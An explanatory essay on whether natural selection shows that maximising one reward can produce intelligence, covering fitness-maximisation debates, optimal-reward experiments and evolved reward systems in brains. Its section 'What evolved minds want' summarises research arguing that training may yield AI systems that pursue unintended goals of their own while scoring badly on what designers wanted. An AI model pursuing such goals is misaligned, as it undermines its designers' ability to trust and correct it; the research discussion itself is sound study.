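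Populations don't always become fitter, though. Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* reviews half a century of counterexamples. In 1964 Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls and settles far from any peak. This happens because sex breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm its offspring. When fitness depends on how common each type is, a population can even settle where fitness is at a minimum.

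The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Animals meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 offspring each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector that meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. If 90% of the animals cooperate, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 offspring and a defector 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors do better, so they spread:

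| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If x is the share of cooperators, a defector's advantage is 1 + x. This is always positive, so x keeps falling towards 0. Mean fitness, 1 + 3x − x², falls with it towards 1, the lowest average the game allows, even though selection favours the fitter type at every moment. Someone choosing x to maximise mean fitness would choose all cooperators and get 3.

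Reinforcement learners reach the same outcome. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a very large population of Cross learners converges on defection in a many-player version of the game. A group of learners can do badly even when they all receive the same reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* analyses a two-partner game with three stable outcomes, worth 10, 6 and 4 to both. A single controller that chose both partners' actions would get 10 at once. Two separate learners get 4, because while each is still trying actions at random, the other loses 3.33 on average by taking the action that leads to 10 and earns 1.33 by taking the cautious action.

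Reinforcement learners can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly. Geng and colleagues study learners that can pay a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, and that value a reward in the next round at a fraction γ of a reward now. One cooperative strategy is to cooperate only after rounds in which both players made the same choice. It is stable if γ is greater than c/(b − c). For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the learners must value a reward in the next round at more than half of a reward now. Repeated meetings can also sustain cooperation under natural selection, which is where biologists had mostly studied such mechanisms. So the prisoner's dilemma does not distinguish selection from reinforcement learning, though it does distinguish both from maximising what the whole group receives.

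### Grafen and the critics

Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and constructed an example. In 1972 George Price worked out how the theorem could still be true. The theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies while each gene's average effect stays the same.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this division for animals that reproduce asexually. At 90% cooperators, the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.19² + 0.1 × 1.71² = 0.325. Mean fitness would rise at that rate if cooperators kept getting 2.7 and defectors 4.6. But as defectors spread, everyone gets worse partners, which lowers mean fitness at a rate of 0.530, so overall it falls at a rate of 0.205. Fisher's theorem gives the 0.325 exactly, but biologists and philosophers disagree about whether that number is the effect of natural selection.

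In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen (2018) argues that it is. Darwin's central point was that selection is automatic and has no foresight. The worsening of partners happens after selection has acted, so Grafen leaves it out. He also leaves out changes that come only from reshuffling genes into new combinations, since those can occur when no type is fitter than another.

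Birch disagrees, because selection itself often changes the average effects of genes by changing how common they are, so one can't subtract that change and call the remainder the effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested a compromise, in which the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. This works only if the "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes in the population. Birch answers that where those frequencies matter, the claim is empty, because selection cannot act without changing them.

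Birch's total is more useful for a comparison with reward, because it determines where the process leads. Grafen's number gives the direction in which selection pushes at one instant. The two are mathematically compatible, and Grafen later modelled the total change in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), with terms for a deteriorating environment, crowding, mutation and selection against extremes.

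A separate dispute concerns individual animals, which behavioural ecologists often treat as if they were trying to maximise their own fitness. The prisoner's dilemma is compatible with this. When all the animals defect, each gets 1 and would get 0 by cooperating, so each is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and Birch counts it as a meaningful kind of maximisation even though the population as a whole does badly.

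Grafen has tried to justify the ecologists' assumption in a project called Formal Darwinism, which proves links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour. For example, he proves that if every individual behaves optimally, no differences in fitness remain for selection to act on, and no available alternative would be favoured if it appeared. He also proves the converse. In a passage that Birch quotes, Grafen concludes that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

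Birch thinks this overstates the result, and he gives a strong counterexample. It resembles sickle-cell anaemia, where people with one copy of a gene variant resist malaria and people with two copies fall ill. Suppose that animals with one copy each of variants A and B are the fittest, and that a population consists entirely of them, so every animal is optimal. If they mate at random, about a quarter of their offspring will be AA and a quarter BB, so half of the next generation is not optimal. The population eventually settles at a stable mixture that still contains less fit animals. Individual optimality and population stability therefore don't guarantee each other. Grafen acknowledges such cases. His proofs also assume that there is no mutation and that all individuals face the same problems, and they still largely assume that fitness does not depend on how common a type is. Okasha and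 Paternotte add that Grafen's "scope for selection" can exist when no actual gene is changing in frequency.

Over a long enough time, mutation may remove genetic obstacles of this kind. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before a final one, where every individual has a best response to the others. Birch notes that the population can reach the final stop only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur. He prefers to look for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, and then check those conditions for each trait. If human intelligence evolved partly through competition among increasingly clever people, it is doubtful that the environment stayed constant for this trait.

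The reward version of the argument from evolution can withstand most of these objections, because it requires only that selection kept favouring cleverer animals in at least one lineage, not that any population reached the highest possible fitness. But Silver and colleagues' reasoning about the pebble collector depended on very high reward, and evolution offers no example of that. Evolution is better evidence that long competition among changing rivals can produce intelligence than that maximising a fixed quantity can.

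### Evolution without an objective

Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, attacks the comparison more directly in *Reward is not enough* (2022). The paper argues that reproductive success cannot be what drove evolution towards intelligence, because the most successful organisms by biomass are plants, with bacteria a distant second. It adds that primates went backwards in reproduction, from litters to single births, and that humans took several million years to outnumber most other mammals.

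These examples are weaker than they look. A wolf's fitness is relative to that of other wolves, so the total mass of the world's grass doesn't affect which wolf leaves more pups. Fitness also depends on how many offspring survive, so one well-fed infant can add more to it than a neglected litter.

Glukhov's second objection is that every ability has drawbacks. Better eyes would help a web-building spider, which sees poorly, catch prey, but they would take resources to maintain. Glukhov argues that such benefits and drawbacks have no common unit, so a single reward cannot balance them. In evolution, though, the number of descendants is a common unit. A spider with better eyes leaves either more offspring than its rivals or fewer, and nobody has to decide in advance how much eyesight matters. The objection applies better to artificial agents, whose designers do have to decide how many broken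 plates are acceptable in exchange for a clean kitchen.

His case is better when he describes evolution as a whole. He says that variation is mostly neutral, and that organisms explore new traits and new resources, which keeps creating opportunities for some organisms and destroying them for others. The process has no direction and does not necessarily produce more complex organisms. Reproduction is necessary for it but is not its objective. He argues that moving to the level of genes does not help, since genes also compete, cooperate and depend on one another.

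Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, turn a similar picture into a theory of adaptation. They are answering "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", which had urged researchers to think of learning as endless adaptation instead of a search for one solution. Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution has two engines. One improves fitness within an existing way of life. The other produces diversity, with no objective, through three mechanisms:

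- niching, in which organisms escape competition by taking up a new way of life,
- coevolution, in which organisms change their surroundings and one another, and so create new problems to solve, and
- minimal criteria, under which an organism has to be good enough to survive and reproduce but doesn't have to be the best.

Hamidi and Deacon conclude that evolution violates the first of Bowling and colleagues' axioms, which requires every pair of options to be comparable. Grass and grasshoppers can both flourish, and there is no fact about which is better. This conclusion is convincing for life as a whole, because no single score ranks every species, but it is less convincing within a species. Both strains in the flask are good enough to survive, but the faster one still takes over, so fitness still ranks rivals that live in the same way.

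They also argue that an animal's separate drives cannot be combined into one reward. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death below some limit, and the best policy may then be to forage with a probability of one half. For any single reward, some policy without randomness does at least as well, so no single reward can require a random policy. But selection does not treat the risk of death as a separate limit. Taking more risks to find more food either raises or lowers the average number of descendants an animal leaves. The argument is about what an animal pursues during its life and does not settle whether fitness itself is a single quantity.

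Their first engine is close to reinforcement learning, but a fixed reward has no obvious counterpart to the second. If our ancestors became intelligent largely because they kept moving into new niches, where new abilities paid off, then the changing problems mattered at least as much as the score. Hamidi and Deacon's case is conceptual, and it doesn't estimate how much of the work each engine did. Nor is the second engine foreign to artificial learning. They mention AMIGo, a system in which one program invents goals for another to learn, and algorithms that store the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall. (Some simulated worlds do without a score altogether and simply let programs survive or die.)

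### A reward for leaving copies

Even if natural selection does not supply a reward, an engineer might write one that has the same effect. Abrantes and colleagues did this in 2020, a year before "Reward is enough" appeared. They accept that in nature the fitness function "is not defined anywhere" and emerges from survival and reproduction, but in a simulation the programmer can count genes.

Their reward depends on kinship, which they define as the fraction of genes two agents share. At every step of its life, an agent receives the sum of its kinship with all living agents, itself included. An agent whose only living relatives are a child and a sister, each sharing half its genes, receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Its last reward is the sum of the same quantity over all steps after its death, with each step counting for a little less than the one before. An agent that maximises the total therefore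 has reason to survive, breed, help its relatives in proportion to their kinship, and leave them well off.

Abrantes and colleagues tested the reward in a small grid world. Agents collect food, eat one unit per step to stay alive, and reproduce when they have stored enough. They can also attack their neighbours, and a killer captures half of its victim's food. In the simpler version, which has five families of genetically identical members, the researchers observed four stages. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and as relatives met more often, violence within families peaked. In the third stage, they learned to recognise and spare their kin, and lived longer than in any other stage. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, and the families grew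 even though lives became shorter.

The researchers compared this method with a well-known evolution strategy, using the same small neural network for both. The reward-trained agents formed larger populations and lived longer. When the best two families from each method were placed in the same world, the reward-trained families consistently drove the others to extinction. In a harder version with sexual reproduction and 32 genes, training steadily improved the survival of the founders' genes, and the agents seemed to gather in one part of the map to find mates.

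This is good evidence that fitness, or something close to it, can serve as a reward. It also answers the objection that fitness arrives too late and with too little detail, because the agents receive a number at every step and can connect it to what they did. This reward still differs from fitness as biologists usually measure it. An agent gets the same reward for ten copies of its genes in a population of twenty as in a population of a thousand, whereas selection depends on the genes' share of the population. Limited food reduces this difference, because every rival eats food that a relative could have eaten.

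The experiment also depends on knowledge no animal has. The program compares the genes of every living agent at every step and estimates an agent's final reward from the prospects of the relatives it leaves behind. Abrantes and colleagues write that the reward is "given by God" and possible only within a simulation. In nature, by their account, evolution can only adjust the reward signals inside the animal, slowly aligning them with fitness while the evolution of other organisms keeps changing what makes an animal fit.

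## The rewards that evolution gave to animals

An animal's brain cannot count the copies of its genes, so it learns from innate rewards. These are signals, such as sweetness, pain relief or company, that the brain treats as good without having learned to.

In the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory of motivation, the primary drives are hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and an animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before one of them weakened. Anything that reliably comes before food, such as a keeper's footsteps, becomes rewarding too. Psychologists call this a secondary reward because the animal has to learn it.

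Animals also work for things that Hull's list left out. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and that will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things, because they worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward.

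Curiosity seems to be innate as well. A follower of Hull could reply that it is a secondary reward, learned because exploring had led these animals to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. A secondary reward also stops being attractive unless food or something similar keeps following it, whereas exploration stays attractive without that.

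Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, explain why an animal needs reward signals. Its senses supply information all the time, but this information is only a very indirect guide to how well the animal is doing or what it should change. Evolution can help by producing brains that turn some sensations into rewards.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a precise problem. (Satinder Singh later became one of the four authors of "Reward is enough".) They start with a learning agent, a set of environments it might be born into, a set of candidate rewards, and a separate fitness measure F that scores a whole life. The agent lives many lives with each candidate reward r. It learns only from r and never sees F. The best reward is

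r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one life and E[…] is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation supervised by Singh and Lewis, took its title from this search.

If one candidate rewards the agent for exactly what F counts, r* by definition does at least as well as that candidate. The experiments were meant to find out whether another reward does better, and what it looks like.

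In the first experiment, the world is a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the two corners vary between environments. Eating keeps the agent from being hungry for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

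Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gives the agent a fixed number for each combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned from them over lives of 75,000 steps. This reward produced the most meals:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although thirst plays no part in fitness. Every reward that did better than the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because when it was too large, agents drank a lot and didn't eat often enough.

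The penalty helps because the agents use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, the agent updates its estimate for the action it just took, using the reward it received and its estimate for the new situation. If only eating is rewarded, then after its first meal the agent values eating at the food square, but not yet the steps that led there. Over later visits it comes to value the last step before the food, then the step before that, and so on back through the gaps in the walls. It learns to value drinking only once this process has reached the water. With a thirst penalty, a single drink changes the reward from −0.05 per step to −0.01, so the agent can start learning immediately that drinking is worthwhile.

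The best reward also divides the work between the two loops. Water is useful in every environment, so the reward can include it, but the agent has to learn where it is because its location varies.

### Playing with boxes

The second experiment produced something like play. The grid now has two boxes, and a closed box always contains food. When the agent opens one, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The food then escapes, and the box stays open until it closes by chance, with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, agents live for 20,000 steps, but there is no food for the first 10,000, so nothing they do in that time can directly increase their fitness.

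The researchers searched through 54,000 rewards. In the best one for this version, a hungry agent got −0.05 in most situations but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. This made opening boxes attractive even when they were empty. Agents spent the first half of their lives finding and opening boxes, so they were ready when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

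The two rewards also led to different habits. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while agents with the best reward moved back and forth between the two boxes. Moving produced more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and reaching the other box usually takes fewer.

### Why a limited learner gains

Fitness would be a good reward for an agent with unlimited time and ability. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that wanting as many descendants as possible "does strictly better" than wanting food or sex if the agent fully understands the world. Wanting intermediate things such as food and sex has evolutionary value when the agent lacks that understanding.

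A third experiment shows how large the difference can be. The agent is a bird in a tiny world with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, but the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model assumes that what the bird can see at the moment is all there is to know. It therefore keeps predicting worms in places where the bird has found them before. Over lives of 10,000 steps, birds with different rewards ate very different numbers of worms:

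| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger reward for actions it has not tried recently | 408.7 |

With a reward for eating alone, most birds got stuck. The third reward, which gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating 0.147, made the birds search the corridors systematically, even though their model was still just as wrong. The birds needed a lasting reward for novelty. Shaping rewards, the temporary hints that programmers often give learners, would not have been enough, because they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and the best behaviour according to the birds' faulty model was the one that got them stuck.

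Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the explanation by varying the limitation. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. When it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the reward for eating was the best possible and adding a reward for novelty did not help. When it could not plan ahead at all, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. At depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

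These worlds are very small, and the researchers chose what each reward could depend on. They included novelty among the options, so the search only had to determine how much it should count. The experiments also did not imitate evolution, since the researchers just tried the candidates, nearly exhaustively in the first two cases. A blind search may not be necessary either. Barto (2010) started from a random reward, repeatedly changed it in whichever direction raised fitness, and found high-performing rewards for both the water and box worlds.

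The results still bear on the claim by Silver and colleagues that the choice of reward matters rather little. Their claim is about agents that come close to maximising their reward, but animals and any machines that engineers can build are limited agents. For a limited agent in the corridors, the choice of reward made a difference of several hundred worms.

### Ackley and Littman's simulated world

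In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which selection determined the agents' reward. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is. The agent inherits this network and cannot change it. The action network chooses the agent's moves. The agent inherits this network's starting weights and adjusts them during its life, using a learning rule that programmers wrote. The rule makes the agent more likely to repeat a move that raised the evaluation and less likely to repeat one that lowered it.

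The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls that injure them. Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that only evolved or only learned. They also tested agents with fixed random networks and agents that moved at random. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone.

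The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
| --- | --- |
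| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

This confirms the original ranking of the three main types, but the advantage of adding evolution to learning is only about 6%, though that is too large to be chance given the number of trials. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The short trials are one likely reason, since 2,000 steps allow only limited evolution, and some of the effects that Ackley and Littman described appeared in runs of more than three million steps.

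The same experiment suggests that survival depends on more than rewards. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the agents' neural networks with short lists of if-then rules that the agents could adjust. Populations with both evolution and learning survived for 1,277 steps on average, about 200 more than with neural networks. Rule-based populations that learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149 steps, which was also longer than neural-network populations that did both.

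In the very long runs, an agent could survive with a bad evaluation network if it inherited an action network that already behaved well, because it had little need to learn. Good instincts can therefore shield bad goals from selection. Such an agent might do well while its instincts fit the world, but start learning the wrong things once they no longer do.

A learning signal can also help even if it doesn't measure anything that selection rewards. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment in which Nolfi and colleagues evolved simulated animals to find food. Each animal had a neural network that learned during life to predict what the animal would sense next. This learning needed no outside teacher, because the next sensation showed whether each prediction was right. In every generation, the 20 best feeders out of 100 left five copies each, with small mutations and without anything they had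 learned. Populations that learned to predict became better at finding food than populations that did not learn, and they improved faster.

### One reward or many

The argument from evolution depends on natural selection being a case of one reward producing intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues reply that selection has one objective but organisms have many. Mammals have innate drives for food, water, sex and company, and none of these is simply a means to another. Even the value an animal places on salt at a given moment depends on several signals, which come from taste receptors, the ingestion of salt and detectors of the blood's concentration.

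Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". On this view, an animal could add up its food, water and company, each multiplied by its importance, and maximise the total. Whether that works depends on the trade-offs available. Suppose an animal can spend each day in one of three places:

| Place | Food | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 10 | 0 |
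| River | 0 | 10 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on food and 1 − w the weight on water. The plain then scores 10w, the river 10(1 − w), and the marsh 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Whatever w is, either the plain or the river scores at least 5, so the marsh never scores highest. But if the animal needs 3 units of each every day, the marsh is the only place it can live. Alternating between the plain and the river would provide 5 units of each per day on average, but the animal would die on the first day. Vamplew and colleagues point out that there are many trade-offs like this, which no fixed weighting can select.

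The example rules out fixed weights but not a single number. If the reward is the smaller of the day's two amounts, the plain and the river score 0 and the marsh scores 4. To give this reward during the day, the brain has to keep track of what the animal has already consumed, so that food is worth a lot when the animal lacks food and nothing when it lacks water. Hunger and thirst work roughly like this. Silver and colleagues also list risk-averse preferences among the things a scalar can represent, and these are not simple weighted sums either. So their reply can still work here, but only with a more complicated formula, which somebody or something has to find.

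Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This seems wrong, since a much larger penalty for pain would be enough to give it priority. Their argument about changing needs is more convincing. An agent that receives separate rewards for food and water can learn where the water is while it is mainly looking for food, and go there as soon as it becomes thirsty. If it received only their sum, it could not tell which part came from water unless it could work that out from its other observations.

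Whichever side is right about animals, evolution is not an example of a learner becoming intelligent from one simple reward. Even if an animal's drives do combine into a single number in its brain, natural selection adjusted the formula for that number over a very long time. The pebble collector gets one point per pebble, without the help of a reward adjusted in this way.

### Different rewards for different parts of the brain

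Steven Byrnes, whose "genome = code" analogy treats evolution as the counterpart of human engineers, objects to a single reward for another reason. He argues that parts of the brain with different jobs need different training signals. His main example is a young songbird with a built-in ability to judge its own song. The part of the brain that controls singing should receive more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food needs nearly the opposite signal, because a bird that sings badly has the most to gain from practice. Poor singers would give up practising if both parts received the first signal, and birds would learn to sing badly if both received the second. Byrnes cites neuroscience research indicating that songbirds' brains use two separate signals.

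He also thinks that some parts of the brain should not learn from reward at all. A camper might wake up to see a huge spider running towards him. If his brain then changed in every way that would make such a bad experience less likely, it might learn to store food outside the tent, but it might also learn to hear scuttling as wind or to stop recognising spiders. To avoid this wishful thinking, perception has to learn from whether it was accurate, not from whether what it detected was good or bad.

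A defender of "Reward is enough" can answer that a single reward for good singing could be sufficient, because a bird that lived long enough would discover that practice leads to more reward later. On this view, the bird's separate signals save it time. The defender can also treat the signals as part of the agent's learning method, which the hypothesis leaves mostly unspecified. This is close to Sutton's own view that reward is enough "for the problem" and not "for the solution". An engineer still needs a method, and the one that evolved in songbirds included more than one reward.

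### Marblestone's thesis

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone proposes that evolved reward and cost functions are the main thing AI researchers have neglected about the brain. (A cost function, or loss function, measures something a learner is trained to reduce, such as its prediction error.) Marblestone is a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research. He contrasts the brain with machine learning, which tends to use mathematically simple objectives such as predicting the next piece of text. He thinks that evolution may have produced many objectives for different areas of the brain, which turn on at different stages of development and together act as a curriculum. Evolution could produce such a curriculum because selection had repeatedly favoured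 what succeeded over what failed.

The theory has to explain how a genome could specify a reward for things that played no part in its evolution. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed that an eminent scientist might hear him describe the scientist's theory badly on a podcast. Genes contain no information about that scientist or about podcasts. His answer draws on Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem of older regions with innate responses and rewards.

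The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. It might make you flinch at something small and dark moving quickly towards you. Another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. This predictor can use everything the cortex has learned, so it comes to react to the word "spider", or to a friend saying there is one on your back. This attaches an innate reaction to a few crude cues to a learned concept. If the same thing happens with innate cues of friendliness and status, shame can become attached to an eminent scientist's opinion.

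This makes the thesis more plausible, because the genome would only have to specify the crude cues. But Marblestone calls the importance of cost functions a "personal hunch" and Byrnes's account very speculative, with no obvious next experiment. Patel suggests that the brain's advantage may lie instead in how it represents sights, sounds and words, so that ideas from different senses can mix. Marblestone accepts that this is possible, and adds that nobody knows what learning algorithm the cortex uses or how its areas are connected, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rewards from everything else.

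The brain's wiring is another candidate. Marblestone mentions work, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, that builds into a vision system the assumption that objects are bounded by surfaces, so that the system needs less training. Innate knowledge of this kind is an alternative to elaborate rewards, though a brain could well have both. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's small world, changing how the agents represented their behaviour helped more than evolution did. That is weak evidence about brains, but it is a reminder that a learner can inherit other things besides a good reward.

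Marblestone's thesis poses a problem for the reward version of the argument from evolution. If he is right, general intelligence depended on a large collection of rewards that selection had tested over millions of years, and a reward as simple as a pebble count would leave out the most important part. A simpler reward might be enough if he is wrong, but the brain's efficiency would then need another explanation.

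### What evolved minds want

A learner with innate rewards comes to want what those rewards led it to, which may not be what selection favoured. The standard example is contraception, which shows that selection for fitness did not produce people who seek fitness. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that a desire for sex served fitness well. Many people now satisfy that desire while using contraception to avoid having children, and hardly anyone feels that they are failing at their purpose by doing so.

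The experiments on optimal rewards help to explain this. The agent that dislikes thirst drinks to avoid being thirsty, even though the dislike was useful because it helped the agent eat more. If its world changed so that thirsty agents could eat, it would still go out of its way to drink. Bailey (2025) observes in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that fixed reward functions limit how well agents can adapt when their world changes. People today understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, so by Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, wanting descendants directly would now serve their fitness better than it once could have. But they inherited their rewards from ancestors who lacked that understanding.

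In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a machine could produce a system that pursues goals of its own. Training searches for a system that scores well on some objective, much as natural selection favours organisms that reproduce. If the system it finds pursues goals, high scores in training show only that pursuing those goals led to high scores in the training environment. In other circumstances the system might pursue its goals competently while scoring badly on what its designers wanted. Hubinger and his colleagues' main real example is evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced human beings with different aims.

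Hubinger and colleagues also noticed that early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To want fitness, humans would have needed an innate model of both, which would have taken a lot of genetic information to specify. Desires for food and for relief from pain are much easier to specify, because they refer to things the body can sense. The researchers noted that a machine does not face the same obstacle if its training data contain plenty of information about its objective.

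Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, agrees with Byrnes that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, and applies this to values. Selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through their reward circuitry and their way of learning. Each person's values then developed from these and from that person's experiences. Once we know someone's brain and upbringing, evolution gives us no further information about what that person will value. Training a neural network adjusts the network itself, as experience adjusts a brain, whereas selection can only adjust the genome that builds the brain. We can also study how billions of people learn, whereas the human species evolved only once.

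Pope adds that selection had almost no chance of producing people who wanted genetic fitness. Selection needs variation, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. He also rejects the usual interpretation of contraception, in which evolution "trained" people in the ancestral world and then "deployed" them in the modern one. People alive today are new learners who inherited their ancestors' reward circuitry. They learned in the modern world, so it is not surprising that they formed different habits.

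Within a lifetime, the gap between rewards and values looks smaller. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs will probably not want a future without dogs. But there is still a gap, as Pope accepts. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but also killed a member of their family. They learned to care about their family partly through reward, but they now care about their family more than the reward.

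Pope shows that contraception is a poor guide to how much a trained system's goals will differ from its training objective, or in what way. He does not show that the system will adopt that objective as its goal, and his own comparison suggests that it may not. Hubinger and colleagues need only one example to establish that such a difference is possible, and humans are one. We cannot infer from the human example how often trained systems will develop unintended goals, because it is a single case and because the genome limited what selection could specify.

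Even on Pope's account, a defender of the evolutionary comparison has reason to worry. If selection succeeded only in giving people desires that were easy to specify, designers may also struggle to make a machine care about something subtle. Evolution could also continue after many failures. The comparison would become closer if engineers let an automated search design a machine's learning rules and rewards, as some researchers have begun to do.

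Pope originally gave evolution about 4% of the weight in predicting how a machine's values would relate to its training. He gave human learning about 60% and other evidence, including results from machine learning, the remaining 36%. He later wrote that he had moved a lot of this weight to current results in machine learning. Both sides have reason to accept that change, because researchers can now put trained systems in unfamiliar situations and see what they pursue. In 2019 few trained systems had anything resembling goals, so researchers had to rely on evidence about people.

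## How much one success can show

The argument from evolution depends on general intelligence not having been an extremely lucky accident. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not establish this, because every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to examine the evidence.

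Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that sonar is different from intelligence. People will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, but they could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it here, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't so hard.

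### Two ways to count observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and the choice of correction can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, civilisations of equal size arise on 900 of them. If it is hard, a civilisation arises on only one. Suppose also that we think the two hypotheses are equally likely before we consider our own existence.

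The Earth was not chosen at random from all the planets with life. Someone who treats it as if it were will reason that the chance of finding a civilisation here was 900 in 1,000 if intelligence is easy and 1 in 1,000 if it is hard. By Bayes's rule, they will then multiply their earlier odds of "easy" against "hard" by 900, the ratio of these chances.

Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if they were a random member of some group of observers (the "reference class"), such as all members of evolved civilisations. Any member of that group is certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether the group comes from 900 planets or from one. This finding is equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay even.

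Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. To apply it, one multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in a situation like one's own who would exist if it were true. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 900 times as many such observers as there are if it is hard.

| Way of reasoning | Odds of easy to hard | Probability of easy |
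| --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth is a random planet with life | 900 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | 900 to 1 | 99.9% |

The even odds depend on the universe being big enough to contain at least one civilisation even if intelligence is hard to evolve. If the chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see, as it is in some cosmological theories. In a small universe, there would probably be no civilisations if intelligence were hard to evolve, so our existence would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

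Shulman illustrates the appeal of self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin. On heads, the show calls one random number from the telephone directory, and on tails it calls 100. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Under self-indication, existing counts as evidence in the same way that getting the call does. A critic can reply that people can observe that they weren't called, but nobody can observe that they don't exist.

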